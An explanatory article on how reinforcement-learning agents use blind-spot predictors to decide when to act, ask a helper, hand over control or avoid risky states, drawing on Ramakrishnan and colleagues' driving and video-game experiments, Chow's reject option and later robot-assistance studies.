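# How agents act on predicted blind spots by deferring, asking for help or avoiding risky states

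## What a blind-spot predictor tells an agent and how the agent can respond

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes a state, which describes its situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the cars around it. It then takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, it learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. The goal is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

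Developers do much of the training of robots and driverless cars in simulators, where experience is easy to gather and a crash harms nobody. But every simulator leaves something out, and the agent may first encounter it on a real road. Researchers call a difference between the conditions of training and those of use a distribution shift. Many respond by building more realistic simulators or by training on deliberately varied ones. A group at MIT and Microsoft Research accepted the gap and trained a second model to estimate where it would lead to serious mistakes. Such an estimate is useful only if the agent can act on it, by asking a person, giving up control or going another way. Each of these reduces the agent's autonomy, delays it or takes up human attention.

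### The ambulance and the white car

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns to steer, turn and stop in a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the agent keeps driving instead of pulling over, because it has no feature that would separate an ambulance from other traffic. In a longer version of the work, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the agent perceives the ambulance and a big white car as exactly the same.

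The policy gives one action per state, and here the white car and the ambulance appear to the agent as the same state. The agent should pull over for the ambulance but drive on beside the white car, where pulling over on a fast road is a bad idea. No amount of training can produce a single action that is right in both situations. Learning from mistakes on the real road does not solve this either, because a policy update made after the ambulance also changes what the agent does beside every white car. The agent needs either a feature that distinguishes the two situations or help from someone who can tell them apart.

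The agent has no reason to be unsure of itself, because driving past a large white vehicle worked every time in the simulator. Uncertainty estimates based on the same incomplete description of the world have the same gap. This is Ramakrishnan and colleagues' main objection to methods in which a robot slows down or explores cautiously when its confidence drops, since the errors that matter here occur where confidence is high. Information about these errors has to come from outside the agent. In the experiments it came from an oracle, a simulated helper that always knows which actions are acceptable in the real world. In practice the helper could be a person or a machine with different sensors. For example, a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects shape but not colour, and a camera can supply the colour.

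### Definition and predictor

Write s_sim for a state as the agent perceives it and s_real for a real situation. Several real situations can map to one s_sim. Let π_sim be the policy from the simulator, and let A(s_real, a) equal 0 if action a is acceptable in s_real and 1 if it is not. Ramakrishnan and colleagues then define s_sim as a blind spot if

there exists an s_real that maps to s_sim with A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1.

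A blind spot is a situation that, as the agent perceives it, matches at least one real situation in which the agent's chosen action would be a serious error. The designer decides how serious an error must be to count. In the experiments, an action counted as unacceptable when its long-run value fell short of the best action's by at least a set margin. A blind spot also depends on the agent's policy as well as the state. An agent that stopped for every large white vehicle would have no blind spot beside the ambulance if its designer could tolerate the needless stops.

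The blind-spot predictor consists of a classifier, which returns the probability that a perceived state is a blind spot, and a threshold, t. When the probability exceeds t, the agent stops acting on its own policy.

The classifier learns from feedback on real situations, for instance from a person who sits in the driver's seat and takes the wheel when the car does something wrong. When the person reports no other kind of disagreement, a single "unacceptable" shows that the state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels can rule one out, because the next white shape may be the ambulance. If an ambulance is present on 2% of visits to a state and visits are independent, the chance of fifty visits in a row without one is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A supervisor could therefore easily see nothing wrong in fifty visits to a blind spot.

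No one can label every state, so the predictor has to generalise to unlabelled ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues explicitly assume that blind spots do not occur at random but correlate with features the agent can perceive. For example, an agent that cannot recognise an ambulance can still register its size and colour, and ambulances tend to be large and white. If nothing the agent perceives correlated with the feature it is missing, the predictor could memorise known blind spots but could not predict new ones.

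### Three ways to respond

In the first response, a query, the agent asks a person or other helper for the right action and then carries on by itself. The car sends a camera image to a remote assistant, is told to pull over, does so and later drives on under its own policy. The experiments with the predictor used this response.

A handover transfers control to a person or another controller for one or more steps. For example, someone might take the wheel until an emergency vehicle has passed. This demands more of the person than answering a question about the scene, because they must understand it well enough to drive through it. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) studied such transfers between an agent and a human who also makes mistakes.

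An agent can avoid flagged states without anyone's help by planning around them. For example, a self-driving car that handles ambulances badly might keep off the streets around a hospital. To do this, the agent needs some idea of where its actions lead, an alternative route, and enough warning to take it, so avoidance is no longer possible once an ambulance is in the next lane.

### From a blind-spot probability to a choice

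Suppose the predictor returns 0.9. If it is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, nine in ten of the states that receive this score are blind spots. A state counts as a blind spot if it has a dangerous look-alike, however rarely that look-alike occurs, so the score doesn't measure how often visits end in an error. Matheson (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”*, an MIT News article on the work, gives the example of an agent that acts correctly nine times out of ten in a situation that should still be labeled a blind spot.

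The probability of an error now, p_e, is therefore the probability that the state is a blind spot multiplied by the share of visits on which the dangerous look-alike would be present if the state is a blind spot. If the blind-spot probability is 0.9 and the look-alike, an ambulance, is present on 2% of visits, p_e is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues want calibrated estimates so that an agent can weigh the likelihood of an error against the burden of asking for help. To do this, the agent also needs to know how likely an error is if a particular state is a blind spot. Their method comes close to supplying this, because it estimates what share of the labels in blind spots are "unacceptable" while it cleans up the feedback. But this estimate is one average for all blind spots, and it depends on which states the feedback happened to cover. An ambulance outside a hospital and an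 ambulance on a farm track would get the same figure. The 2018 paper leaves the trade-off between the harm of a mistake and the burden of a query to later work.

For a single step, the agent can weigh the trade-off by comparing the expected losses of its three options and choosing the option with the lowest. The form of the rule below and all its figures are illustrative and don't describe a published system.

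- Act: p_e × C
- Ask: c_q + p_h × C
- Avoid: d + p_r × C

C is the penalty for an error, c_q the penalty for a query and d the penalty for the detour, all in the same units. p_h is the probability that an error happens even though the agent asked for help, because the helper misjudged the picture or answered late. p_r is the probability of an error on the detour, which has its own hazards.

Let C be 100. Acting alone then has an expected loss of 0.018 × 100 = 1.8. If a query carries a penalty of 1 and the chance of an error after asking is 0.002, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.002 × 100 = 1.2. If the detour carries a penalty of 1.5 and the chance of an error is 0.001, avoiding has an expected loss of 1.5 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.6. Asking has the lowest expected loss, so the agent should ask. The table shows what happens when one figure changes and the others stay the same.

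| | Act | Ask | Avoid | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Ask |
| Query costs 2, not 1 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | Avoid |
| Look-alike on 1% of visits, not 2% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Act |

Avoiding the risky state becomes better than asking for help once the query cost exceeds 1.4. If the helper is a little busier than expected, the query cost rises past that threshold and the car takes the longer route.

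The last row matters more for the design of predictors. The blind-spot probability is still 0.9, but the agent does best to drive on. Asking here would be excessive deference, which means asking, handing over or avoiding when acting alone would have been better. It is just as easy to defer too little. A state with a blind-spot probability of only 0.3, where the dangerous look-alike is present on 10% of visits, has a p_e of 0.03 and is riskier than the state in the last row.

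If the agent can only ask or act, it should ask once p_e exceeds c_q/C + p_h, which is 0.012 with the starting figures. Dividing this by the frequency of the look-alike gives the threshold for the predictor's output, which is 0.6 at a frequency of 2%, 0.06 at 20% and 1.2 at 1%. A probability can't exceed 1, so at 1% the agent should never ask. The original predictor has one threshold for all states, which is right only where the look-alikes are about equally common and the errors about equally bad.

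The line for a handover is like the one for asking, except that the fixed term is larger, because a handover takes up a person for longer, and the person's chance of an error over the whole period replaces p_h.

### Chow's reject option

The idea of weighing the consequences of answering against those of declining to answer dates from early work on machines that read print. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A rejected character could go to a slower and more careful process, such as a clerk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper on the same subject. That model assigns a penalty to a wrong label and a fixed penalty to abstaining. The best strategy is to abstain whenever the expected penalty for the best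 available label exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

In the simplest case, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of c. If the most likely label has probability m, giving that label has an expected penalty of 1 − m, so the classifier should reject when 1 − m is at least c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the same rule as rejecting when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c. An agent deciding whether to act or ask makes the same comparison if its helper never errs and it has no detour available. If the penalty for asking is one hundredth of the penalty for an error, c is 0.01, and the agent must be more than 99% sure to answer by itself.

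Later work on the reject option distinguishes two grounds for abstaining, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies the first where the right label is ambiguous given what the classifier can observe, and the second where there was little or no training data. Blind spots don't fit either category very well. The right action beside the white shape is ambiguous, but the simulator's data don't show this because the right action in the simulator was always the same. The state isn't novel to the agent either, because it has seen plenty of white shapes. A reject option built only on the simulator's data would therefore accept this state. A blind-spot predictor adds evidence from the real world about where Chow's probabilities are wrong.

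The cost-based model also needs the costs of a query and an error on one scale. These are hard to compare here, because a query takes seconds of an operator's time while an error may injure someone. Franc and colleagues analyse two alternatives that need no reject cost. In the first, the designer caps the expected loss on the cases the classifier handles alone, and has it handle as many as the cap allows. In the second, the designer fixes the share of cases the classifier must handle alone, and minimises the expected loss on those. For an agent that can only act or ask for help, the second alternative amounts to a ceiling on the query rate, the share of steps at which it asks. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, a cut-off on expected loss with at most some randomisation at the boundary, although the cut-off is computed differently in each.

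So a company that cannot put a price on a collision could still get a sensible rule by letting its cars call for help on at most one step in a hundred. But it must rank states by expected loss, which can give a different order from ranking them by blind-spot probability, as it did for the states with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. Errors in the estimates also lead to worse decisions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

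### Horvitz and the cost of interrupting

Eric Horvitz, who later co-wrote the blind-spot papers, worked out a three-option version for office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). The paper describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, open the calendar and fill in an appointment, or ask first.

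Leave asking aside for a moment. There are four outcomes, since the program acts or does not and the user wants the service or does not, and each outcome has a utility. The expected utility of acting is p times the utility of a wanted action plus (1 − p) times that of an unwanted one, and the formula for doing nothing has the same shape. Plotted against p, these are two straight lines, and they cross at

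p* = L / (L + G),

where L is what the user loses when the program acts unasked and unwanted, compared with doing nothing, and G is what the user gains when it acts and the user did want it. Above p* the program should act. Asking adds a third line. A needless question usually annoys less than a needless appointment, while a question before a wanted appointment is a little worse than the appointment straight away, so asking tends to be best in the middle. This produces two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting.

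Comparing acting, asking and avoiding also gives two thresholds if the errors that remain after asking or avoiding increase with the risk. Suppose the helper fails to prevent one error in nine and the detour leaves one in eighteen, which reproduces the starting values of 0.002 and 0.001. The agent should then act alone while p_e is below about 0.011, ask between 0.011 and 0.09, and avoid the state above 0.09. At high risk, even a fairly reliable helper lets through enough errors to justify the detour.

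Horvitz also lets the utilities vary with circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises p*, and a hurried user loses more when the program fails to act, which lowers it. He measured how long users wanted to spend on a message before the program offered help. This time increased with message length and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. For a vehicle, c_q also varies. It is higher when the remote assistant is busy with another car, and it includes the time the car spends waiting for an answer in moving traffic.

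### Beyond a single step

Each choice an agent makes affects which state it reaches next and whom it can still ask for help, whereas a character-recognition system receives the same next character whether it accepts or rejects the current one.

In the third row of the table, acting alone costs 0.9 and asking costs 1.2, so an agent using the one-step rule acts. But if driving on takes the car into a tunnel without a phone signal, where p_e is 0.03 and the agent can't ask for help, the next stretch has an expected cost of 3. A helper asked now would send the car along a surface road, where the next stretch costs 1.2. The total is then 3.9 for acting and 2.4 for asking. To choose the better option, the agent has to add to each one the expected cost of everything that follows, assuming it chooses well later, so it needs a model of where its actions lead.

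The agent also learns from the helper's answers. If the helper replies "pull over", the state is certainly a blind spot, and the agent can treat it as one from then on. If the reply is "drive on", the estimate barely changes. With a look-alike on 2% of visits, Bayes' rule moves the blind-spot probability from 0.9 to 0.898. It would take 89 such replies in a row to bring the probability below the threshold of 0.6 and end the queries. A one-step rule counts the penalty for each query but ignores the benefit to later visits.

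The predictor may also become less reliable as the agent moves. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed this with predictors trained on demonstrations, in which the agent watches a helper perform the task. A skilled helper stays well away from danger, so the demonstrations contain few or no labels for states close to it. When the predictor predicts little risk and the agent acts alone, the agent can move into this unlabelled region, where the predictor is no longer accurate and the agent does not know to ask for help.

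## Asking for the right action in Catcher and FlappyBird

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested their predictor in two small video games, Catcher and FlappyBird. In each, an agent learned on one version of the game, which served as the simulator, and then played a changed version that stood in for the real world. The changed version contained a danger that depended on something the agent couldn't observe.

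### A hidden feature in each game

In Catcher, a fruit falls straight down at constant speed while the agent controls a paddle at the bottom of the screen. At each step the agent can move the paddle left, move it right or leave it where it is. It observes the paddle's horizontal position, x_p, and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions, x_f and y_f. In the simulator the reward is W − |x_p − x_f|, where W is the width of the screen, so the agent learns to get under the fruit and stay there.

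In the real version, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruits on the right half are bad. For a bad fruit, the reward is |x_p − x_f|, which grows as the paddle moves away, and the agent loses 100 points when the paddle is directly underneath. The three numbers do not include the type of fruit, so the agent heads for every fruit.

In FlappyBird, a bird has to fly through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe. The agent observes the heights of both pipes and of the bird, the bird's velocity and its distance from the pipes. It can flap upwards or do nothing and fall. It earns 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing and earns 0.1 each time it flies above a set height, so it learns to fly high and swoop down to the gap. In the real version, some pipes are steel and others copper, but the agent can't observe which. Copper pipes close to the ground can cause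 a heavy wind, and the bird should stay low near them. The agent then earns 0.1 for flying low and loses 100 for flying high.

Both games satisfy the assumption that blind spots correlate with something the agent perceives. In Catcher, bad fruits fall only on the right, and the agent observes where a fruit is. In FlappyBird, the wind occurs at pipes near the ground, and the agent observes how high the pipes are. The games therefore test whether a predictor can learn such a correlation from limited feedback, not how often one exists in real-world settings.

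During the test, the agent follows the policy it learned in the simulator. When the predictor's output passes the threshold, the agent asks the oracle for the best action, takes it and returns to its own policy at the next step. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared this agent with one that never asks and one that asks at every step. Queries carry no penalty in either game, so the agent that always asks, which is in effect the oracle playing the game, sets the upper limit on performance.

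### Labels from corrections and demonstrations

To build the oracle, the researchers trained another agent on the real version with the hidden feature visible and used its estimates of each action's long-run value. A strict oracle accepts only the best action, while a lenient one rejects only the mistakes that lose the most value (the top 5% of all possible mistakes in Catcher and the top 30% in FlappyBird).

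The predictor can learn from this oracle in several ways, and three of them matter for the results:

- **Corrections.** The agent plays while the oracle watches. The oracle interrupts an unacceptable action and supplies a better one, and its silence counts as "acceptable".
- **Demonstrations.** The oracle plays while the agent compares each move with the one it would have made. A difference counts as "unacceptable", even though both moves may have been fine.
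- **Reviewed demonstrations.** The oracle plays first, then goes through the differences and decides which of the agent's intended moves really would have been unacceptable.

Reviewing a demonstration removes false labels, which should improve the predictor, but it can't change which states the demonstration covered. An oracle playing Catcher stays away from bad fruits, so its demonstrations tend to miss the states near them. Corrections follow the agent's own path, which leads towards the bad fruit until the oracle steps in.

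### The FlappyBird scores

The table gives the results that Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported for FlappyBird. The "gap closed" columns, calculated from their scores, show how far each predictor moves the agent's score from that of never asking (0%) towards that of always asking (100%).

| | Strict oracle: reward | Query rate | Gap closed | Lenient oracle: reward | Query rate | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
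| Always ask | 12.69 | 100% | 100% | 12.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Never ask | −318.77 | 0% | 0% | −316.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | 52% | −125.44 | 14% | 58% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | 36% | −186.46 | 23% | 39% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | 51% | −373.46 | 5% | −17% |

With a lenient oracle, the predictor trained on corrections closes 58% of the gap while the agent asks at 14% of steps. That is a large gain per query, but the agent still scores 138 points less than it would by always asking, a difference larger than the 100-point penalty for flying high near copper.

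Whether asking at 14% of steps is a good compromise depends on the penalty for each query, which the scores leave out. Suppose that asking at every step carried a penalty of X points per game, and that games are about equally long. Always asking then nets 12.66 − X, and the corrections predictor nets −125.44 − 0.14X. The predictor beats both always asking and never asking when X is between about 161 and 1,362. Always asking does best below that range, and never asking does best above it. The agent trained on plain demonstrations does worse than the corrections agent whatever the penalty, because it asks more often and scores lower.

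Small differences in the table deserve little weight. A strict oracle accepts only the best move, so any action that differs from the demonstrated one is unacceptable, and reviewing the differences changes no labels. The reviewed and unreviewed versions still differ by 47 points, which can only come from chance or from the later processing, which handles the two kinds of label differently.

### Why reviewed demonstrations failed

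With a lenient oracle, the agent trained on reviewed demonstrations scored −373.46, worse than if it had never asked. The failure starts in the first steps of the approach to a copper pipe. The oracle demonstrates flying low, whereas the agent would have flapped upwards, so these states are first labelled "unacceptable". In the review, the lenient oracle judges a flap there acceptable, and the states are relabelled as safe. The agent therefore flies up without asking and is soon high above the pipe. No demonstration went there, so the predictor has no labels for this region and the agent doesn't ask there either.

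Ramakrishnan and colleagues found the same failure in Catcher. When the agent is far from a bad fruit, moving towards it is acceptable, so the agent approaches and reaches states that the demonstrations never covered. Without the review, the agent's false labels make it safer, because it treats every difference from the oracle as a warning. It asks for help while it is still far from the fruit, and the oracle sends it in the other direction.

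The way the oracle judges an action contributes to this. Its value estimates assume the best possible play after the current move, so one flap upwards lowers the estimated value only slightly, since an expert could still bring the bird down in time. But the agent won't bring it down, because its own policy is to fly high. A label based on what happens when the agent takes the action and then continues under its own policy would mark the danger earlier. Corrections partly make up for this because the oracle follows the agent's own path and can object later, when a move would lower the value more.

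This explains why the score is about as bad as that of an agent that never asks, which also flies high, but not why it is another 57 points lower. The occasional query may keep the bird in the air longer and so expose it to more penalties, or the difference may be chance. The published table has no error bars, and 57 points is not much more than the 47-point difference in score between two sets of identical labels.

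### A better classifier with a lower reward

In the 2020 experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues dropped the assumption that the demonstrator always plays perfectly. The new demonstrator in Catcher picked at random among the acceptable actions. The researchers also tried an agent whose training in the simulator had stopped early. Each predictor received 50,000 labels from unreviewed demonstrations.

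The predictors were evaluated by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen blind spot a higher score than a randomly chosen safe state. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.6 with a perfect demonstrator and 0.96 with the random but acceptable demonstrator. Yet the agent with the worse classifier earned 44.9 points, while the agent with the better one lost 9.7.

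The next table gives the results for all four combinations. Label accuracy is the share of states that the researchers' method classified correctly when it combined the noisy labels. The F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most blind spots and raises few false alarms. The table reports it for states that appeared in the training data.

| Demonstrator | Agent's simulator training | Label accuracy | F1 | Reward | Query rate |
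|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Complete | 0.477 | 0.134 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Acceptable | Complete | 0.929 | 0.628 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Perfect | Cut short | 0.388 | 0.333 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Acceptable | Cut short | 0.944 | 0.481 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

The two lower rows are hard to compare with the upper ones. An agent with incomplete training sometimes fails to move under a bad fruit, which happens to be the right action in the real version, so it scores higher than a fully trained agent even without any queries. The reversal is clearest in the first two rows, where only the demonstrator differs.

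A state usually has several conflicting labels, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a statistical method from 1979, combines them. It starts with a rough guess about which states are blind spots. From this it estimates how common blind spots are overall and how often blind spots and safe states receive each label. It then uses these estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

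With a perfect demonstrator, the agent and the oracle always agree on the left half of the screen but sometimes differ on the right, even in safe states. The algorithm separates states without any disagreement from all the others, so it groups many safe states on the right with the blind spots. This makes the classifier inaccurate and the agent cautious.

With the random demonstrator, disagreements occur in safe states everywhere. They are still far more common in blind spots, because the demonstrator never makes the unacceptable move that the agent would make under a bad fruit. The algorithm can now tell safe states from blind spots, but it underestimates how common blind spots are.

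The researchers hold back 30% of the data and choose the threshold so that the share of held-back states above it matches the estimated frequency. If the estimate is 10%, the predictor flags roughly the top tenth of states. If the estimate is too low, the threshold is too high, and the agent misses dangerous states that its classifier ranked correctly. More labels made this worse, because they increased the algorithm's confidence in its low estimate, and the reward fell.

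Ramakrishnan and colleagues confirmed this by setting the frequency to its true value. The agent with the better classifier then earned much more than the agent with the worse one. Nobody knows the true frequency in practice, so they also tried a mixture of demonstrations. The agent used 33% of its label budget on perfect demonstrations, to estimate the frequency cautiously, and 67% on acceptable ones, to train the classifier. It did much better than with acceptable demonstrations alone.

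Even the true frequency of blind spots is the wrong basis for a threshold, because it doesn't reflect the penalty for a mistake. If 100 of 1,000 states are blind spots, the method flags about 100 states whether a mistake loses 2 points or 2,000. The researchers also tuned the classifier for F1, which gives equal weight to missed blind spots and false alarms. In 2018 they noted that a designer could choose a different threshold when errors carry a larger penalty than queries, but in 2020 they still left this trade-off to future work. A rule that minimizes expected loss would set the threshold from the penalties.

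The games can't show what that threshold should be, because queries carry no penalty and so are always worth making. The agent with the worse classifier also asked almost twice as often as the other. If both agents lost the same number of points per query, its advantage would disappear once the penalty for asking at every step exceeded about 407 points per game. A test of the classifier alone therefore can't predict how the agent will perform, because the reward also depends on the threshold and the penalty per query, but the result doesn't show that a poor classifier is preferable.

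### Later tests of when to ask

Sun, Li and Tian (2026) ran into the opposite problem in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation*, where they trained a predictor to decide when a robot arm needs help. The arm runs on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, and the helper is GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. A call for help is a handover rather than a query, because Astra can move the arm for many steps before it returns control.

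To create the training labels, the researchers had π0.5 attempt the task several times from each of 5,055 saved simulator states and recorded the share of attempts that failed. This method requires no human feedback. It also estimates how likely a failure is, which is closer to the quantity used in a cost calculation than the probability that a state has a dangerous look-alike.

Over 200 test episodes, the combined system completed 97.5% of tasks, against 95.5% for π0.5 alone. The difference is four episodes, which could easily be due to chance. The predictor's record at spotting trouble is more impressive, because the robot completed all 139 episodes in which it didn't call for help. But it called for help in the other 61, and in 48 of those Astra returned control without moving the arm. The calls were also slow, and across all episodes the arm took 2.58 steps per second, compared with 8.25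 for π0.5 alone.

The combined system clearly deferred too often on one group of tasks, called Object. π0.5 completed all 50 episodes without help, yet the combined system called Astra in 19. When Sun and colleagues let π0.5 continue alone from the states where it had first called, it succeeded in 91 of 95 attempts. They think the tasks were easy and the training data contained too many failures. Those extra failures seem to have made the robot ask too often, whereas in Catcher an estimate that was too low made the agent ask too rarely.

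Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, set a threshold from costs. Their simulated robot has just failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. In units of one retry, the correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. A script stands in for the person and gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% and a wrong cause 5%.

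If the robot's diagnosis is correct with probability p, acting has an expected cost of 11 − 10p and asking has an expected cost of 6 − 1.5p. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.59, so the robot should ask when p is lower. The threshold rises to 0.82 if a question costs 1 and falls to 0.24 if it costs 6, and if a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to open vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models' rate of asking did not track a fourfold change in the penalty for asking, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Stating the penalties in a prompt was therefore not enough to get the models to ask at the right times. The researchers recommend computing whether to ask outside the model, from its measured accuracy.

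Some of the failures in their simulator also have a hidden cause, as with the copper pipes. When an object slips from the gripper, the cause may be a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface, none of which the camera shows. Their best image classifier identified the cause 55% of the time, while a classifier that used the robot's force sensors reached 99%. When another sensor on the robot can reveal the missing feature, the robot can check it before interrupting anyone.

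### Spreading labels to states the agent never reached

Corrections produced the best FlappyBird scores, but the oracle turns the agent away before it gets into serious danger, so the predictor receives no labels from the most dangerous states. This hurts performance in Catcher when a game begins with the paddle already close to a bad fruit, because the agent never encountered that situation during training and doesn't know to ask for help.

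To measure the loss, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent play without interruption while the oracle only recorded labels. The resulting predictor was much better, but doing this outside a game would mean letting the agent make all its mistakes in the real world.

The safer alternative spreads labels forward. The system first learns a transition model from the corrections data, which estimates the next state from the current state and the agent's action. For every "unacceptable" label, the system predicts the states the agent would have reached over the next few steps and labels those "unacceptable" as well.

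Suppose the oracle stops the paddle four columns from a bad fruit. The transition model predicts that the paddle would have moved to three, two and then one column away, and the system labels all three states. If a later game starts two columns from a fruit in the same area, the predictor can flag the state and the agent asks for the right action, even though no one labelled that state directly.

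In Catcher this brought the agent to about the same performance as the unsafe method. In FlappyBird it moved the reward closer to that of always asking. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also added the spread labels to a small set of demonstrations, and in Catcher the mixture did considerably better than the demonstrations alone.

Spreading labels to predicted states can cause false alarms. A few steps after a correction, the bird may already be past the copper pipe, where flying high is harmless. If the system labels that state "unacceptable", the agent will ask for help it doesn't need. The mistake may also be hard to undo. One "unacceptable" label from a correction counts as proof of a blind spot, and if the system treats spread labels the same way, later "acceptable" labels can't clear the state. The researchers consider a little excess caution better than the original gap, and suggest that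 the label could weaken with each predicted step.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) later examined how far to spread a correction in a driving experiment. Its method retrains the agent's policy and doesn't predict when to ask, but it also assumes that a correction applies beyond the state where it was given. When a person takes over, the method assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the agent's in the next L predicted states.

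The share of successful test drives rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps, then levelled off and fell. Four steps is about 0.4 seconds of driving. Cai and colleagues explain the peak with a theorem that bounds how far the trained agent can fall short of the person:

shortfall = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist).

Here ε is the error left over from training, and δ_pref measures how often the copied correction is wrong. δ_dist measures how much the states in the data differ from those the agent visits by itself. A larger L covers more of the states the agent will reach, which reduces δ_dist. But it also applies the correction further from the moment the person made it, which increases δ_pref.

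With a trained network in place of the human, spreading raised the share of test drives the agent completed in this simulator from 42%, when it learned from the corrections without the predicted states, to 81%. The forecasts didn't have to be exact, since the agent still completed 78% with a simple formula for the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary. The best distance will differ between tasks, and the researchers used six steps for a robot arm fitting a ring over a peg.

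### Real people instead of an oracle

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' query experiments used an oracle instead of a person. The oracle knows the value of every action and answers immediately, without fatigue. It supplied up to 50,000 labels for a game whose state consists of three numbers. A person giving one label a second would need about 14 hours to supply that many. A camera image contains far more numbers, and the researchers expected to have to compress such inputs before combining labels or learning a transition model.

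Later work has closed part of this gap. Sun and colleagues' predictor uses 3,116 numbers per decision, most of them taken from the internal activity of π0.5, although its helper was another model. In Cai and colleagues' study, people supervised a simulated car with a game controller. After 10,000 steps of training, the agent completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best competing method. People also controlled the car for fewer steps, 2,900 instead of 4,900. But they could see the car's predicted path on the screen, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of spreading corrections.

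People also don't intervene exactly when an action becomes unacceptable. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm, and note that the decision to step in doesn't always match whether the robot is failing. If a blind-spot predictor treats one "unacceptable" label as proof, a single nervous intervention could make the agent ask for help in a harmless state from then on.

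Timing causes errors in the other direction. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that human reflexes are slow, so a correction may arrive after the agent has left the state it was meant for, and the label is then attached to the wrong state. Wang and Fitzgerald found useful information in the moments before a correction. They assumed that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in, and their model predicted the time left before the correction with an average error of about one second. This suggests that some labels should extend to earlier states as well as later ones. Wang and Fitzgerald tested their model on recorded corrections and have not yet used it to control a robot.

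## Handing control to the human or the agent, whichever is less likely to fail

The oracle in Catcher and FlappyBird never misjudged an action. A person who takes over from a self-driving car may drive badly in situations the car handles well, so a handover can introduce a new error. In 2019, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the helper blind spots too. They trained one predictor to estimate p_a, the probability that the current situation is a blind spot for the agent, and another to estimate p_h, the same probability for the human. At every step, the agent acts if p_a is at most p_h, and otherwise the human acts.

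### Ambulances defeat the agent and trucks defeat the human

In the study's driving task, a car on a three-lane highway can move left, move right or stay in its lane. The real highway has both trucks and ambulances, but the agent learned in a simulator with cars and trucks and no ambulances, so it drives badly near ambulances. The human knows how to behave around ambulances but drives badly near trucks, because they are used to roads without large vehicles.

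The researchers also changed Catcher so that each fruit has a colour and a size. In the simulator the fruits are red or blue but all the same size, so the agent learns to ignore size. The "human" is a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that has only practised on blue fruits, some large and some small. In the real version, the agent fails on large blue fruits and the human on small red ones. Because the human is simulated, the experiment tests how to combine two sets of errors, not how people behave.

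In the earlier games the agent couldn't observe the fruit's type or the pipe's metal. Here its sensors register size and ambulances, but it learned to ignore them because they made no difference in the simulator. Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose to hand over control rather than retrain the agent with these features included, because learning the right action everywhere can take much more data than learning where the current policy fails.

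They also define a blind spot slightly differently. A real state s is a blind spot for the agent if

Q*(s, π*(s)) − Q*(s, π_a(s)) > ε,

where Q* is the long-run value of an action in the real world, π* is the best policy, π_a is the agent's policy and ε is a margin. The definition for the human is the same, with the human's policy in place of π_a. This definition applies to the real state instead of the perceived one, so p_a comes closer to the chance of a costly error on this particular visit.

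### Labels from disagreements

The system has plenty of simulator experience and a small number of human demonstrations. The demonstrations come from a restricted version of the real world in which the human is comfortable, such as roads with ambulances but no trucks. No labels mark which actions were mistakes, so the system has to infer them from disagreements between the agent and the human.

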